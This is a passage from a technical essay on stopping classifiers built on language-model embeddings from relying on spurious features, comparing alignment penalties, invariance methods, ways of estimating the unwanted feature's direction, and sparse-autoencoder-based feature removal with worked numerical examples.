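The alignment penalty acts directly only on the first term. The second term comes from the correlation between the target feature and the unwanted one, and the third from everything else in the text that correlates with the unwanted feature. In the two-feature example, the weights (0.5, 0) make the first term zero but leave a covariance of 0.4. The approximation is good only when the other two terms are small, and then there is little indirect influence to remove. Wu and colleagues found that the penalty gave better accuracy than exclusion alone, but that is not evidence that the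 correlation has gone.

Keeping the correlation is usually good for a designer who wants to remove a shortcut. "Indirect influence" covers two situations that call for different treatment. In one, something else in the text stands in for the unwanted feature, such as the name Alice in a job application. If the designer estimates *v* from pairs of applications in which both the name and the pronouns change, *v* includes the name's effect on the embedding, and *w*·*v* = 0 cancels the combined effect of name and pronouns. If only the pronouns change, the classifier can still use the name.

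In the other situation, a core feature correlates with the unwanted one. A nursing qualification correlates with gender, but it bears on whether someone can work as a nurse. A classifier whose predictions had zero correlation with gender would have to discount the qualification or compensate for it by favouring men. Wu and colleagues' claim therefore holds for stand-ins but not for core features.

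Some designers do want zero correlation, for instance because a policy requires equal average scores for men and women, or because they believe that the labels themselves are biased. They can get it from the same penalty by choosing a different *v*. For a feature that is either present or absent,

Cov(*w*·*x*, *N*) = *p*(1 − *p*) *w*·(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

where *p* is the share of texts with the feature, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the mean embeddings with and without it. Penalising alignment with this difference of means is thus the same as penalising the covariance. In the two-feature example the difference is (1.6, 2), and the weights perpendicular to it are proportional to (1, −0.8). A designer who wants counterfactual invariance but takes the raw difference of means from confounded training data will get zero correlation instead.

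### Which independence the causal structure implies

Counterfactual invariance is hard to observe, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of it in ordinary data. They proved that the sign to look for depends on how the data were generated.

In some tasks the label comes before the text. A film critic forms an opinion, which determines the star rating, and then writes a review to explain it. If the unwanted feature is the film's genre, a counterfactually invariant classifier's scores are independent of genre given the rating. The two-feature example has the same structure because the label generates the core feature, and the classifier that doesn't rely on the spurious feature satisfies this condition.

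In other tasks the text comes before the label, as when readers see a product review and then vote on whether it was helpful. Suppose the unwanted feature is the review's sentiment, and it correlates with the votes because of a common cause: people who buy books write more cheerful reviews and also vote more generously. The scores of a counterfactually invariant classifier are then independent of sentiment without conditioning on the label. If the correlation comes instead from how the data were selected, the scores are again independent of sentiment given the label, provided the correlation is purely spurious.

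Using the wrong condition can make a classifier rely on the shortcut. Suppose a review's helpfulness, the label, is *y* = *q* + *s*, where *q* is writing quality and *s* is sentiment, which stands in for product type. Quality and sentiment are independent. A score equal to *q* is counterfactually invariant and independent of sentiment. But among equally helpful reviews, the more cheerful ones are less well written, because *q* = *y* − *s*, so the score is not independent of sentiment given the label. The only linear scores that meet that condition are multiples of *q* + *s*, which rely on sentiment as much as on quality.

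Veitch and colleagues turned both conditions into penalties. They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. With scores *f*(*X*), unwanted feature *Z* and label *Y*, the penalties are

- for independence: MMD(*f*(*X*) when *Z* = 0, *f*(*X*) when *Z* = 1)
- for independence given the label: the same distance computed separately for *Y* = 0 and *Y* = 1, then added up.

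They tested the penalties by fine-tuning BERT. In one experiment they planted a shortcut in Amazon reviews by altering "the" and "a", for example to "thexxxxx", in a way that correlated with the review's score. They then switched the alteration in each test review. The prediction changed in 1.4% of reviews with the penalty for independence given the label, which matches this task's structure. The best result with the other penalty was 2.8%, and classifiers that resisted the switch well under that penalty had very low accuracy. In another experiment, on unaltered reviews, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than ordinary training did. BERT is an old model, but the theorem about causal structure applies to any classifier.

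Among counterfactually invariant classifiers, the one with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution also has the lowest expected loss on any distribution with the same causal structure and label frequencies, even if the spurious correlation has changed. Veitch and colleagues prove this for tasks in which the label comes first, and for other tasks under extra assumptions. In the two-feature example, the classifier that doesn't use the shortcut is 84% accurate however often the shortcut agrees with the label.

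The independence conditions are signs of counterfactual invariance, but a classifier can meet them without being invariant. For example, if a classifier's scores reproduce every training label exactly, they are independent of the shortcut given the label, even if the classifier used only the shortcut.

Perfect confounding makes both independence conditions useless. The shortcut has only one value for each label, so every classifier satisfies independence given the label. Outright independence rules out any score that contains information about the label. The alignment penalty still works if the designer can get *v* from other data.

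### Penalties on sensitivity

The idea of penalising a model's response to a known change is much older than language-model embeddings. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1991), in *Tangent Prop*, wanted a network that reads handwritten digits to give the same output when a digit is slightly rotated or shifted. They rotated each image by a tiny angle, subtracted the original and divided by the angle. The result, called a tangent vector, is the direction in which the image's pixels move as it rotates. For invariance, the penalty is

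Σ ‖*G*′(*x*)*t*(*x*)‖²

summed over the training images and the chosen transformations. Here *t*(*x*) is the tangent vector and *G*′(*x*) contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels.

For a linear classifier with a single output, *G*′(*x*) is just *w*. If the tangent vector is the same *v* for every example, each term becomes (*w*·*v*)², so the alignment penalty is a special case of tangent propagation. Simard and colleagues could compute a separate tangent vector for each image because they knew exactly how a rotation changes pixels. There is no formula for how a mention of religion changes an embedding, so the designer of an alignment penalty has to estimate the direction from examples. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017), a successor to *Tangent Prop*, also estimates its tangent vectors, using a network trained to generate images.

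An alternative to tangent propagation is to train on rotated copies of the images. Simard and colleagues compared the two on a small curve-fitting problem, where tangent propagation reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data and training on copies after 8,000. In a nonlinear network, a zero derivative guarantees invariance only to small changes, but a linear classifier has the same derivative everywhere, so *w*·*v* = 0 gives invariance to changes of any size along *v*.

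Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let the designer mark irrelevant parts of individual examples instead of specifying a transformation. Their penalty is

λ Σₙ Σ_d (*A*ₙ_d · ∂/∂*x*ₙ_d Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²

where *A*ₙ_d is 1 if the designer has marked coordinate *d* of example *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and *p*ₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class *k*. The designer can leave most examples unmarked.

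Ross and colleagues trained a network on small coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. The network always learned the corner rule. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every training step included some marked ones. An embedding has no coordinate that a designer could mark in this way, so the penalty has to use a direction instead.

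A similar-looking penalty uses the gradient of the loss instead of the log-probabilities, and it has a serious flaw. Under squared loss, the gradient along *v* is proportional to *r*(*w*·*v*), where *r* is the classifier's error on the example. The penalty is therefore proportional to

(average of *r*²) × (*w*·*v*)²

As Fel and colleagues point out, this penalty is zero whenever the classifier fits the training labels exactly, even if it relies only on the shortcut. Under perfect confounding with noiseless features, the weights (0, 1) fit every label, so the penalty does not discourage them. The problem is milder with logistic loss, where (*w*·*v*)² is multiplied by the average of (1 − *p*)², and *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. This factor shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes confident in the correct labels.

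Fel and colleagues attribute the loss-gradient penalty to Ross and colleagues, but the formula in *Right for the Right Reasons* behaves differently. With two classes, the derivative of log *p* + log(1 − *p*) with respect to the score is 1 − 2*p*. Applied to a direction *v*, the penalty on one example is therefore

(1 − 2*p*)²(*w*·*v*)²

The factor (1 − 2*p*)² is 0.96 when the classifier is 99% sure and zero when it is undecided. The published penalty therefore stays active when the classifier fits the labels confidently, but it is weak on uncertain examples, where a change in the shortcut is most likely to change the prediction. The alignment penalty lacks this factor and depends only on *w*·*v*.

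### Invariance across domains and environments

Other methods do not require the designer to name the unwanted feature. They use data from several sources and look for features that behave the same way in all of them.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, start with labelled examples from one source and unlabelled examples from the place where the classifier will be used. One part of their network computes features, a second predicts the label from them, and a third tries to tell which of the two sources an example came from. The training objective is

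L_label − λL_source

The first two parts minimise this objective, while the third minimises its own loss, L_source. The features therefore become useful for predicting the label but not for identifying the source. Ganin and colleagues do this with ordinary gradient descent by inserting a layer that passes the features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient during backpropagation.

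If training succeeds completely, the features are independent of the source, and so is every score computed from them. Enforcing this independence can destroy core evidence, as in the two-feature example. If toxic comments are more common on one forum than on another, a good toxicity feature should have a different distribution on each. For this reason, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that methods which match feature distributions sometimes enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

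Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. The designer divides labelled training data into environments, such as forums or hospitals. Training looks for features Φ and a classifier β that solve

minimise the average of *R*ₑ(Φ, β), subject to β minimising *R*ₑ(Φ, ·) in every environment *e*

where *R*ₑ is the loss in environment *e*. This problem is hard to solve, so in practice training adds the penalty λ‖∇_β *R*ₑ‖² for each environment. For a convex loss, the gradient is zero exactly when β is the best classifier for that environment.

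In the two-feature example, suppose that the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one environment and 70% in the other. Under squared loss, the best weights on the core feature and the shortcut are (0.265, 0.588) in the first environment and (0.457, 0.217) in the second, so no single classifier on both features is best in both environments. With the core feature alone, the best weight is 0.5 in each environment, which satisfies the constraint.

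Invariant risk minimization is much less reliable when there are many shortcuts. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others have a relation that varies by environment. They proved that, for linear models, the method recovers the ideal classifier if there are more environments than dimensions of varying features. Otherwise, the solution relies on the varying features. With texts from five hospitals, the method could therefore fail with as few as five shortcut dimensions, and an embedding can contain thousands.

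Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a nonlinear model can nearly minimise the penalised objective and look almost identical to the ideal classifier on the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained model in sufficiently different environments. If the shortcuts' correlations with the label are reversed in those environments, its accuracy is close to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of the method can miss the intended invariance and generalise worse than ordinary training, even on very simple problems.

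The alignment penalty needs only one environment, even under perfect confounding, because the designer supplies the spurious directions. But it does not protect against shortcuts that nobody has identified, whereas invariant risk minimisation sometimes can.

Anchor regression, a method from statistics, also uses differences between sources but lets the designer choose how much invariance to impose. The designer supplies an anchor, a variable such as the forum each comment came from. Training splits each error *e* = *y* − *w*·*x* − *b* into a part *ê* that a linear model can predict from the anchor and a remainder, and minimises the average of

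(*e* − *ê*)² + γ*ê*²

With γ = 1 this is ordinary least squares. Larger values of γ push the errors towards zero correlation with the anchor, which protects against larger shifts of the kind the anchor already causes in the training data.

Using the shortcut itself as the anchor fails if the shortcut is an exact linear function of the embedding. Ordinary least squares already makes the errors uncorrelated with everything in the embedding, so *ê* is zero and raising γ changes nothing. In the two-feature example, the classifier would keep its shortcut weight of 0.588 however large γ became.

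## Which direction stands for the unwanted feature

The alignment penalty acts only on the vector *v* that the designer supplies, and the designer has to estimate *v* from example texts. Suppose the designer has embeddings of some comments that mention Islam and some that do not. The designer could train a second probe to detect the mention and use its weights as *v*, or use the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings. These two vectors can point in quite different directions, and penalising alignment with the probe's weights can leave much of the classifier's reliance on the mention in place.

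### Patterns and filters

Brain researchers ran into the same problem when they trained linear classifiers on recordings from many sensors, for example to tell which hand a person was imagining moving. A sensor can get a large weight without picking up the relevant activity, but researchers often took a large weight as a sign that it did. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained this mistake in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1), even though the second sensor picks up none of the signal.

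When the signal grows by 1, the recordings move by (1, 0), which is the signal's pattern. The weights (1, −1) are its filter, the direction that best reads out the signal. A filter has to respond to the signal and cancel everything else that varies in the recordings. According to *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), this other variation largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights.

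A designer can estimate both vectors for an embedding by regression. Let *N* be the unwanted feature, and assume that it varies independently of everything else in the example texts. Regressing each coordinate of the embedding on *N* separately gives the pattern:

Cov(*x*, *N*) / Var(*N*) = *v*

For a feature that is either present or absent, this is the difference of means. For a feature with degrees, such as the length of a text, it is the change in the embedding per unit of the feature. Regressing *N* on all the coordinates at once gives the filter:

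Σ⁻¹Cov(*x*, *N*) = Var(*N*) Σ⁻¹*v*

The filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. The alignment penalty needs the pattern, because *w*·*v* is the change in the score only if *v* is the direction in which the embedding moves.

A small example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that embeddings have two coordinates, each with variance 1, and that the covariance between them is 0.8:

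Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

Half of the comments mention Islam, and a mention raises the first coordinate by 1 without affecting the second, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter is proportional to (1, −0.8), because the second coordinate helps cancel variation in the first that is unrelated to the mention. If the remaining variation is normally distributed, a threshold on the first coordinate alone correctly identifies whether a comment mentions Islam 72% of the time, compared with 93% for a threshold on the filter's output.

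The filter is a poor direction to penalise. An infinitely strong penalty on it leaves weights proportional to (0.8, 1), which are orthogonal to the filter because 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0. These weights still have a cosine of 0.62 with the pattern, so adding a mention of Islam to a comment raises the score by 0.8, about half of the score's standard deviation. The same penalty on the pattern leaves weights proportional to (0, 1), so the mention has no effect on the score.

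A designer who already has a probe for the unwanted feature can convert its filter into a pattern. Haufe and colleagues prove that, for a filter *f*, the corresponding pattern is

Σ*f* / Var(*f*·*x*)

In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), and the variance of the filter's output is also 0.36, so the formula returns (1, 0). The converted direction is the pattern of whatever the probe detects, so if the probe responds to the topic of immigration as well as to Islam, the direction reflects both.

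The pattern and the filter are parallel if the embedding's coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rarely true of real embeddings. Training the probe with a strong ridge penalty also brings them closer to parallel. The penalty replaces Σ⁻¹ with (Σ + μ*I*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, and the filter turns towards the difference of means as μ grows. Two probes for the same feature can therefore give different directions simply because their ridge penalties differ.

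A sparse autoencoder has two vectors for each latent. The encoder uses one to read the latent's activation from the embedding, and the decoder uses the other to write the latent back into the embedding. Fel and colleagues identify the encoder vector as a filter and the decoder vector as a pattern, so the penalty should use the decoder vector.

### Changing the coordinates

Another reason to prefer the pattern is that the penalty should not depend on how the designer happens to write down the embeddings. Suppose that the designer replaces every embedding *x* with *Mx*, where *M* is an invertible matrix, for example to put all the coordinates on a common scale. A classifier with the weights *M*⁻ᵀ*w* then gives every text the same score as before. The pattern becomes *Mv*, and the inner product does not change:

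(*M*⁻ᵀ*w*)·(*Mv*) = *w*·*v*

A filter changes in the same way as the classifier's weights, from *f* to *M*⁻ᵀ*f*. Their inner product becomes *w*ᵀ*M*⁻¹*M*⁻ᵀ*f*, which generally differs from *w*·*f*.

In the example, the classifier (0.8, 1) is perpendicular to the filter (1, −0.8). If the designer multiplies the second coordinate by 10, the same classifier has weights (0.8, 0.1) and the filter becomes (1, −0.08). The inner product of the classifier and the filter is now 0.79 instead of zero, although no text's score has changed. The classifier's inner product with the pattern is 0.8 in both cases. If the designer also rescales the pattern to length 1, the strength of the penalty may change, but a classifier that did not rely on the feature before the rescaling still does not.

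Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, showed the same effect in simulated data. They multiplied the coordinate that carried the feature by 1,000, and the probe's weights turned away from the pattern because a larger coordinate needs a smaller weight. Giving all the coordinates the same variance solves this problem. It does not remove correlations between coordinates, and it would not help in the example above, where both variances were already equal. In image-recognition networks, Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling brought the probes' weights closer to the true direction, but the difference of means was closer still.

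### Experiments on the choice of direction

The most direct evidence comes from image networks, where researchers can add a feature to an image and measure how the internal activations change. Dreyer and colleagues added three artefacts: extra brightness in X-rays of hands, a hidden message in the least significant bits of skin images, and a timestamp in everyday photographs. For each image, they subtracted the activations without the artefact from the activations with it. They measured the cosine between the average true change and each estimated direction.

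In VGG-16, directions computed from the covariance between activations and artefact labels had cosines above 0.9. Directions from four kinds of probe, including logistic and ridge regression, had cosines below 0.6. Alignment with the change in a single image was lower, partly because some artefacts barely alter some images, as when a black timestamp is added to a dark background.

Dreyer and colleagues also drew heatmaps of the image regions each direction responded to. For all three planted artefacts, the probes' heatmaps looked as sensible as the covariance direction's, so a plausible heatmap is weak evidence that a direction is right. But when they trained networks with a gradient penalty along each direction, the covariance direction gave the highest accuracy on images with the artefact in all three cases.

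Choosing the direction that best detects the feature can also give the wrong one. Pahde and colleagues compared support vector machines, a common kind of linear probe, with the difference of means on three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. The difference of means was closer to the true direction in every layer, but the probes were better at separating images with the feature from images without it.

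Fel and colleagues tested how much the choice of direction affects worst-group accuracy, using their perfectly confounded bird images, fixed embeddings and a penalty along one direction. The difference of means gave about 90%, and the weights of a logistic probe trained on the same balanced images gave about 80%. In a related experiment on the same task with a linear classifier, all seven of their measures of reliance gave more than 95%, so the form of the penalty mattered much less than its direction.

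They also tried directions between and beyond these two. For a direction *v* of length 1, let *R*² be the squared correlation between *v*·*x* and the unwanted feature, and let *V* be the variance of *v*·*x*. They chose the direction that maximises

*R*² × *V*^γ

With γ = 0, only detection counts, and the result is Fisher's discriminant, which is the filter. As γ grows, the direction turns towards the one along which embeddings vary most, whatever the cause. At γ = 1, the direction is the difference of means. Since *R*² = Cov(*v*·*x*, *N*)² / (*V* Var(*N*)), multiplying by *V* leaves (*v*·Cov(*x*, *N*))² / Var(*N*). This is largest when *v* is parallel to Cov(*x*, *N*), which is itself parallel to the difference of means.

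Worst-group accuracy was lowest at the Fisher end, about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. It rose quickly with γ, stayed roughly level between γ = 1 and γ = 2, and then fell. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier scored about 1.5 percentage points higher than with the difference of means, while the linear one did no better. Fel and colleagues suggest that the filter acts on directions in which embeddings vary little, so the classifier can still use the background where it varies a lot.

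Sampling error may account for part of the Fisher direction's poor result. The researchers estimated these directions from 512 images whose embeddings have 384 coordinates. Computing a Fisher direction requires inverting a covariance matrix, which amplifies the errors that come from estimating it on so few images. That would be a practical reason to avoid filters, as well as the theoretical one. The difference of means requires no inversion and has no settings to tune.

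All these experiments used images. The argument for the pattern applies equally to text, but the size of the gap between the logistic probe and the difference of means depends on the covariance of the embeddings, so it may not be ten percentage points in a language model. A designer can repeat Dreyer and colleagues' measurement on text by editing some comments to add or remove the unwanted feature, then comparing the estimated direction with the average change in the embedding.

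### Estimating the direction on confounded data

The difference of means is the pattern only if the texts with the feature and the texts without it are alike on average in every other respect. In Klein's equation, *x* = *Tu* + *Nv* + ε, the difference of means is

*v* + (*P*(*T* = 1 | *N* = 1) − *P*(*T* = 1 | *N* = 0))*u* + (difference in the mean of ε)

If 90% of the comments that mention Islam are toxic, compared with 10% of the others, the estimate contains 0.8*u*, where *u* is the core feature's own pattern. With perfect confounding it contains all of *u*, and the training data can't be used to separate the two features.

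In the two-feature example, which has the same proportions, the difference of means is proportional to (0.8, 1), whereas the shortcut's true pattern is (0, 1). As the previous section showed, an infinitely strong penalty on this contaminated direction leads to zero correlation, with the classifier using the shortcut in reverse. The effect is less obvious at finite strengths. With both directions scaled to length 1, worst-group accuracy is as follows.

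| λ | Penalty on (0, 1) | Penalty on (0.8, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 1 | 66% | 47% |
| 4.6 | 80% | 84% |
| 9 | 82% | 75% |
| ∞ | 84% | 58% |

Under the contaminated penalty, the core weight stays at 0.265 as λ increases, while the shortcut weight falls from 0.588 through zero to −0.212. At λ = 4.6 the shortcut weight is almost zero, and the classifier performs as well as if the designer had known the true pattern. Increasing λ further worsens performance on the worst group. A large λ would work with the correct direction, but the contaminated one requires the designer to find the right λ, which takes counterexamples that could have been used to correct the direction.

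A probe can be less vulnerable to this error than the difference of means. Regressing the shortcut on both coordinates of the confounded data gives the correct weights, (0, 1), because the second coordinate already gives the shortcut exactly. If that coordinate also contained noise with variance 1, the probe's weights would be proportional to (0.59, 1). Their cosine with the true pattern would be 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the difference of means. The probe does better here partly because the patterns of the core feature and the shortcut are perpendicular. If they were not, cancelling the core feature would turn the probe's weights away from the shortcut's pattern.

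But probes trained on natural data do pick up correlated features. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and horses, from the activations of an image network. The probe for cars also responded to roads and vegetation. For each object, they collected images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing it, then trained a second probe to tell these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second probe had seen no example of the object, yet it detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probe. The two probes' weights had an average cosine of 0.62, whereas the weights for two related objects, sinks and toilets, had a cosine of 0.44.

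The difference of means had the same weakness. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, its accuracy fell from 80% to 54%, and that of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Some of this drop may be because the edited images look unnatural. More training images improved the probes but not the difference of means. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' explanation is that if 99 of 100 car images contain a road, the one exception hardly changes the mean, whereas a classifier can adjust its weights to get the exception right.

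Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that the difference of means may nevertheless be suitable for removing biases, because it captures everything that correlates with the concept. This helps when other features can stand in for the unwanted one, but not if one of the correlated features is the core feature.

### Balanced and paired texts

Collecting more texts with the same correlation makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the contamination, so the designer has to change the comparison. One option is to compare only texts with the same label and then average the differences over the labels. In the two-feature example, the core feature has the same mean for both values of the shortcut within each label, so each difference is (0, 2) and the contamination disappears. A sample with equal numbers of texts in all four combinations of label and shortcut gives the same result.

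Comparing texts with the same label can also introduce an error, depending on how the data arose. In the earlier example, a review's helpfulness is its quality plus its sentiment, so the more cheerful of two equally helpful reviews is less well written. Comparing cheerful and gloomy reviews within a label therefore gives the pattern of sentiment minus the pattern of quality, whereas comparing them without regard to label gives the pattern of sentiment alone. The designer needs to balance the core feature, and balancing the label does this only if the core feature is unrelated to the shortcut among texts with the same label.

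Edited pairs, such as Klein's biographies, avoid the problem. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels everything the edit left unchanged. The pairs need no labels for the main task and need not match the training data's mix of labels and shortcuts, so they work even when the two are perfectly confounded in that data. Fel and colleagues obtained the background direction for their bird images this way, without using the birds' classes.

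Pairs also require fewer texts. Suppose that the true pattern has length 1, and let *R*² be the variance of the individual differences, added up over all the coordinates. The mean of *n* differences then misses the pattern by an error with an average squared length of *R*²/*n*. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of this error is usually perpendicular to the pattern, so the cosine between the estimate and the pattern is roughly

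1 / √(1 + *R*²/*n*)

With *R* = 2 and 64 pairs, the cosine is 0.97. For two groups of *n* unrelated texts each, 2*S*² replaces *R*², where *S*² is the total variance of the embeddings within a group. Texts differ in topic, style and length, so *S* is usually much larger than *R*. If *S* is 5, the designer needs 800 texts in each group to reach the same cosine.

The accuracy of a pattern estimated from paired texts depends on what the edits change. If every edit that adds a mention of Islam also makes the comment longer, the estimate includes the pattern for length. Varying the wording and position of the edits, and removing the mention in some pairs instead of adding it, reduces such side effects.

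### When one direction is too few

One pattern may not be enough if the unwanted feature has several forms, such as mentions of different religions, or if its effect depends on the rest of the text, as with the jokes and news comments in the previous section. Suppose that a mention of Islam moves the embeddings of jokes by (1, 0.5, 0) and those of news comments by (1, −0.5, 0). With equal numbers of each, the mean difference is (1, 0, 0). A classifier with weights (0, 1, 1) is perpendicular to this difference, but the mention still raises every joke's score by 0.5 and lowers every news comment's score by 0.5.

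Fel and colleagues extend the penalty to a subspace, the space that several directions span, and build it from paired differences δ₁ to δₙ:

1. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1. This is the first direction.
2. Subtract the average from each difference and remove what remains along the first direction.
3. Find the principal components of the remainders, which are the perpendicular directions along which they vary most.
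4. Keep the first *r* − 1 of these, and put all *r* directions into the columns of a matrix *V*.

Training then adds λ‖*V*ᵀ*w*‖² to the loss. In the example, the remainders are (0, 0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5, 0), so the second direction is (0, 1, 0). A strong penalty with *r* = 2 leaves the classifier only the third coordinate, so the mention no longer affects either kind of comment.

In the chest X-ray experiments, subspaces of eight directions worked better than a single direction. Each pair consisted of X-rays from two patients with the same diagnosis, one with stronger signs of the shortcut than the other. Matching the diagnosis keeps the diagnosis out of the average difference. But the difference within each pair still contains everything else that distinguishes the two patients, including disease severity, so some of the extra directions may carry core evidence. This risk is lower when each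 pair is an original and its edited version, but such pairs are harder to make for X-rays than for text.

A designer can also avoid choosing *r* by penalising the average squared change in the score over the pairs:

(1/*n*) Σ(*w*·δᵢ)² = (*w*·δ̄)² + Var(*w*·δᵢ)

Here δ̄ is the mean difference. The first term is the ordinary alignment penalty, and the second penalises changes that differ from text to text. In the example, the sum is *w*₁² + 0.25*w*₂². The second coefficient is a quarter of the first because the mention moves embeddings half as far along the second coordinate. The combined penalty is tangent propagation with a separate tangent vector for each pair. The subspace penalty penalises all its directions equally, so it removes small effects more thoroughly but also fully penalises directions that reflect little more than noise.

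Penalising too many directions can take useful evidence away from the classifier, while penalising too few leaves some of its reliance on the unwanted feature in place. Fel and colleagues chose the number of directions, *r*, by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires counterexamples. Without them, a designer can set some edited pairs aside, train with different values of *r*, and measure how much the edit still changes the score on those pairs. Adding directions has no visible benefit once it stops reducing that change.

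## Finding the unwanted features automatically with sparse autoencoders

To estimate a direction from paired or balanced texts, the designer has to name the unwanted feature first. This method misses shortcuts that the designer hasn't thought of, and collecting labelled texts for every possible shortcut would be expensive. A sparse autoencoder can produce a long list of candidate directions from unlabelled text, and a language model can then pick out the features that the classifier should not use.

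A sparse autoencoder learns vectors *v*₁ to *v*_C, usually many more than the embedding has numbers, and rewrites each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*v*₁ + … + *a*_C*v*_C

The weight *a*ⱼ is the activation of latent *j*, and for any one text nearly all the activations are zero. Training adjusts the vectors to bring the sum as close as possible to the original embedding. Because only a few latents are active at once, training tends to produce vectors that match patterns found in many texts, and people can often name these patterns. Researchers find out what a latent responds to by reading the texts that activate it most.

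Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of this approach on language-model embeddings. They took the embedding of each text from layer 16 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers. Their autoencoder has 65,536 latents and keeps only the 20 largest activations for each embedding. The method has six steps:

1. Pre-train the autoencoder on general text. Wu and colleagues used about 711,000 user queries from public datasets.
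2. Fine-tune it on the training texts for the task. Many latents are "dead", meaning that they never activate on these texts. Fine-tuning trains the dead latents to reconstruct the residual, the part of each embedding that the other latents miss.
3. Describe each latent. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, reads the ten text spans that activate the latent most and summarises what they share. It can also answer that it sees no pattern. In a separate conversation, the same model checks the summary against the spans.
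4. Judge each latent. GPT-4o-mini rates how relevant the summary is to the task, on a scale of "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" and "No", following written guidelines. Latents with a clear meaning but low relevance go on the list of unwanted features.
5. Subtract the flagged latents from every embedding in which they are active.
6. Train a logistic regression on the result, with the absolute-value alignment penalty on the flagged latents' vectors.

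Fine-tuning brought many latents into use. The number of dead latents fell from 29,498 to 12,185 on the toxicity data, from 27,796 to 15,860 on the reward-modelling data and from 33,985 to 25,056 on the medical data. The autoencoder's normalised reconstruction error, which is zero for a perfect copy, fell from about 0.45–0.50 to 0.23–0.34.

In this autoencoder, each latent uses the same vector to compute its activation from the embedding and to reconstruct the embedding. The previous section called the vector in the first role a filter and in the second a pattern, and the penalty requires the pattern. According to Fel and colleagues, the two coincide only if all the latents' vectors are perpendicular to one another. That is impossible for 65,536 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so the flagged vectors are at best approximate patterns.

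### Results on three tasks

Wu and colleagues trained the toxicity classifier on conversations from HH-RLHF, a public dataset with one subset of ordinary requests for help and another in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They tested it on 2,853 real user queries from another dataset, ToxicChat, of which 7.33% are toxic. They trained the reward model on HH-RLHF's helpfulness subset alone and tested it on 2,985 pairs of conversations from RewardBench. The diagnosis classifier's task was to distinguish pneumonia from upper respiratory tract infection. Its training and test data both came from Dxy, a set of 529 conversations between patients and doctors.

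The table gives F1 scores as averages and standard deviations over six training runs.

| Method | Toxicity | Reward modelling | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping only | 41.0 ± 2.4 | 69.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 3.7 |
| Ridge penalty | 42.7 ± 2.3 | 69.2 ± 1.0 | 63.9 ± 2.3 |
| Label smoothing | 40.4 ± 1.3 | 69.0 ± 1.0 | 65.2 ± 3.6 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.8 ± 1.8 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 3.8 |
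| Full method | 50.4 ± 0.6 | 72.4 ± 0.1 | 68.2 ± 6.1 |
| Full method without fine-tuning the autoencoder | 49.5 ± 0.7 | 70.9 ± 0.2 | 63.3 ± 9.2 |
| Subtraction without the penalty | 40.8 ± 2.5 | 67.5 ± 1.3 | 64.1 ± 4.2 |

Early stopping ends training when validation performance stops improving, and the other methods in the table use it too. Label smoothing replaces the labels 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. Spectral regularisation penalises the largest singular value of the classifier's weight matrix.

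The full method had the highest score on all three tasks. Subtracting the latents without the penalty gave scores close to or below those of early stopping alone. Fine-tuning the autoencoder made little difference for toxicity, but without it the method scored below spectral regularisation in reward modelling and no better than early stopping in diagnosis.

Wu and colleagues also tried embeddings from layers 8, 24 and 32 for reward modelling. The full method beat early stopping at every layer, and both did best in the middle layers. Performance on this task was stable over a wide range of β.

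The toxicity result is the strongest evidence that the method removes shortcuts. The two HH-RLHF subsets probably differ in many ways besides toxicity, so a classifier trained to separate them can learn those other differences, much as Fomin's probes could learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. Those differences are unlikely to help on ToxicChat, where the full method beats the best baseline by 5.6 points.

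The reported toxicity figures don't add up, however. ToxicChat's 2,853 queries include about 209 toxic ones, and Wu and colleagues give the full method an accuracy of 75.6%, which means about 696 errors. Even if the classifier had caught every toxic query, its F1 would be only

2 × 209 / (2 × 209 + 696) = 37.5%

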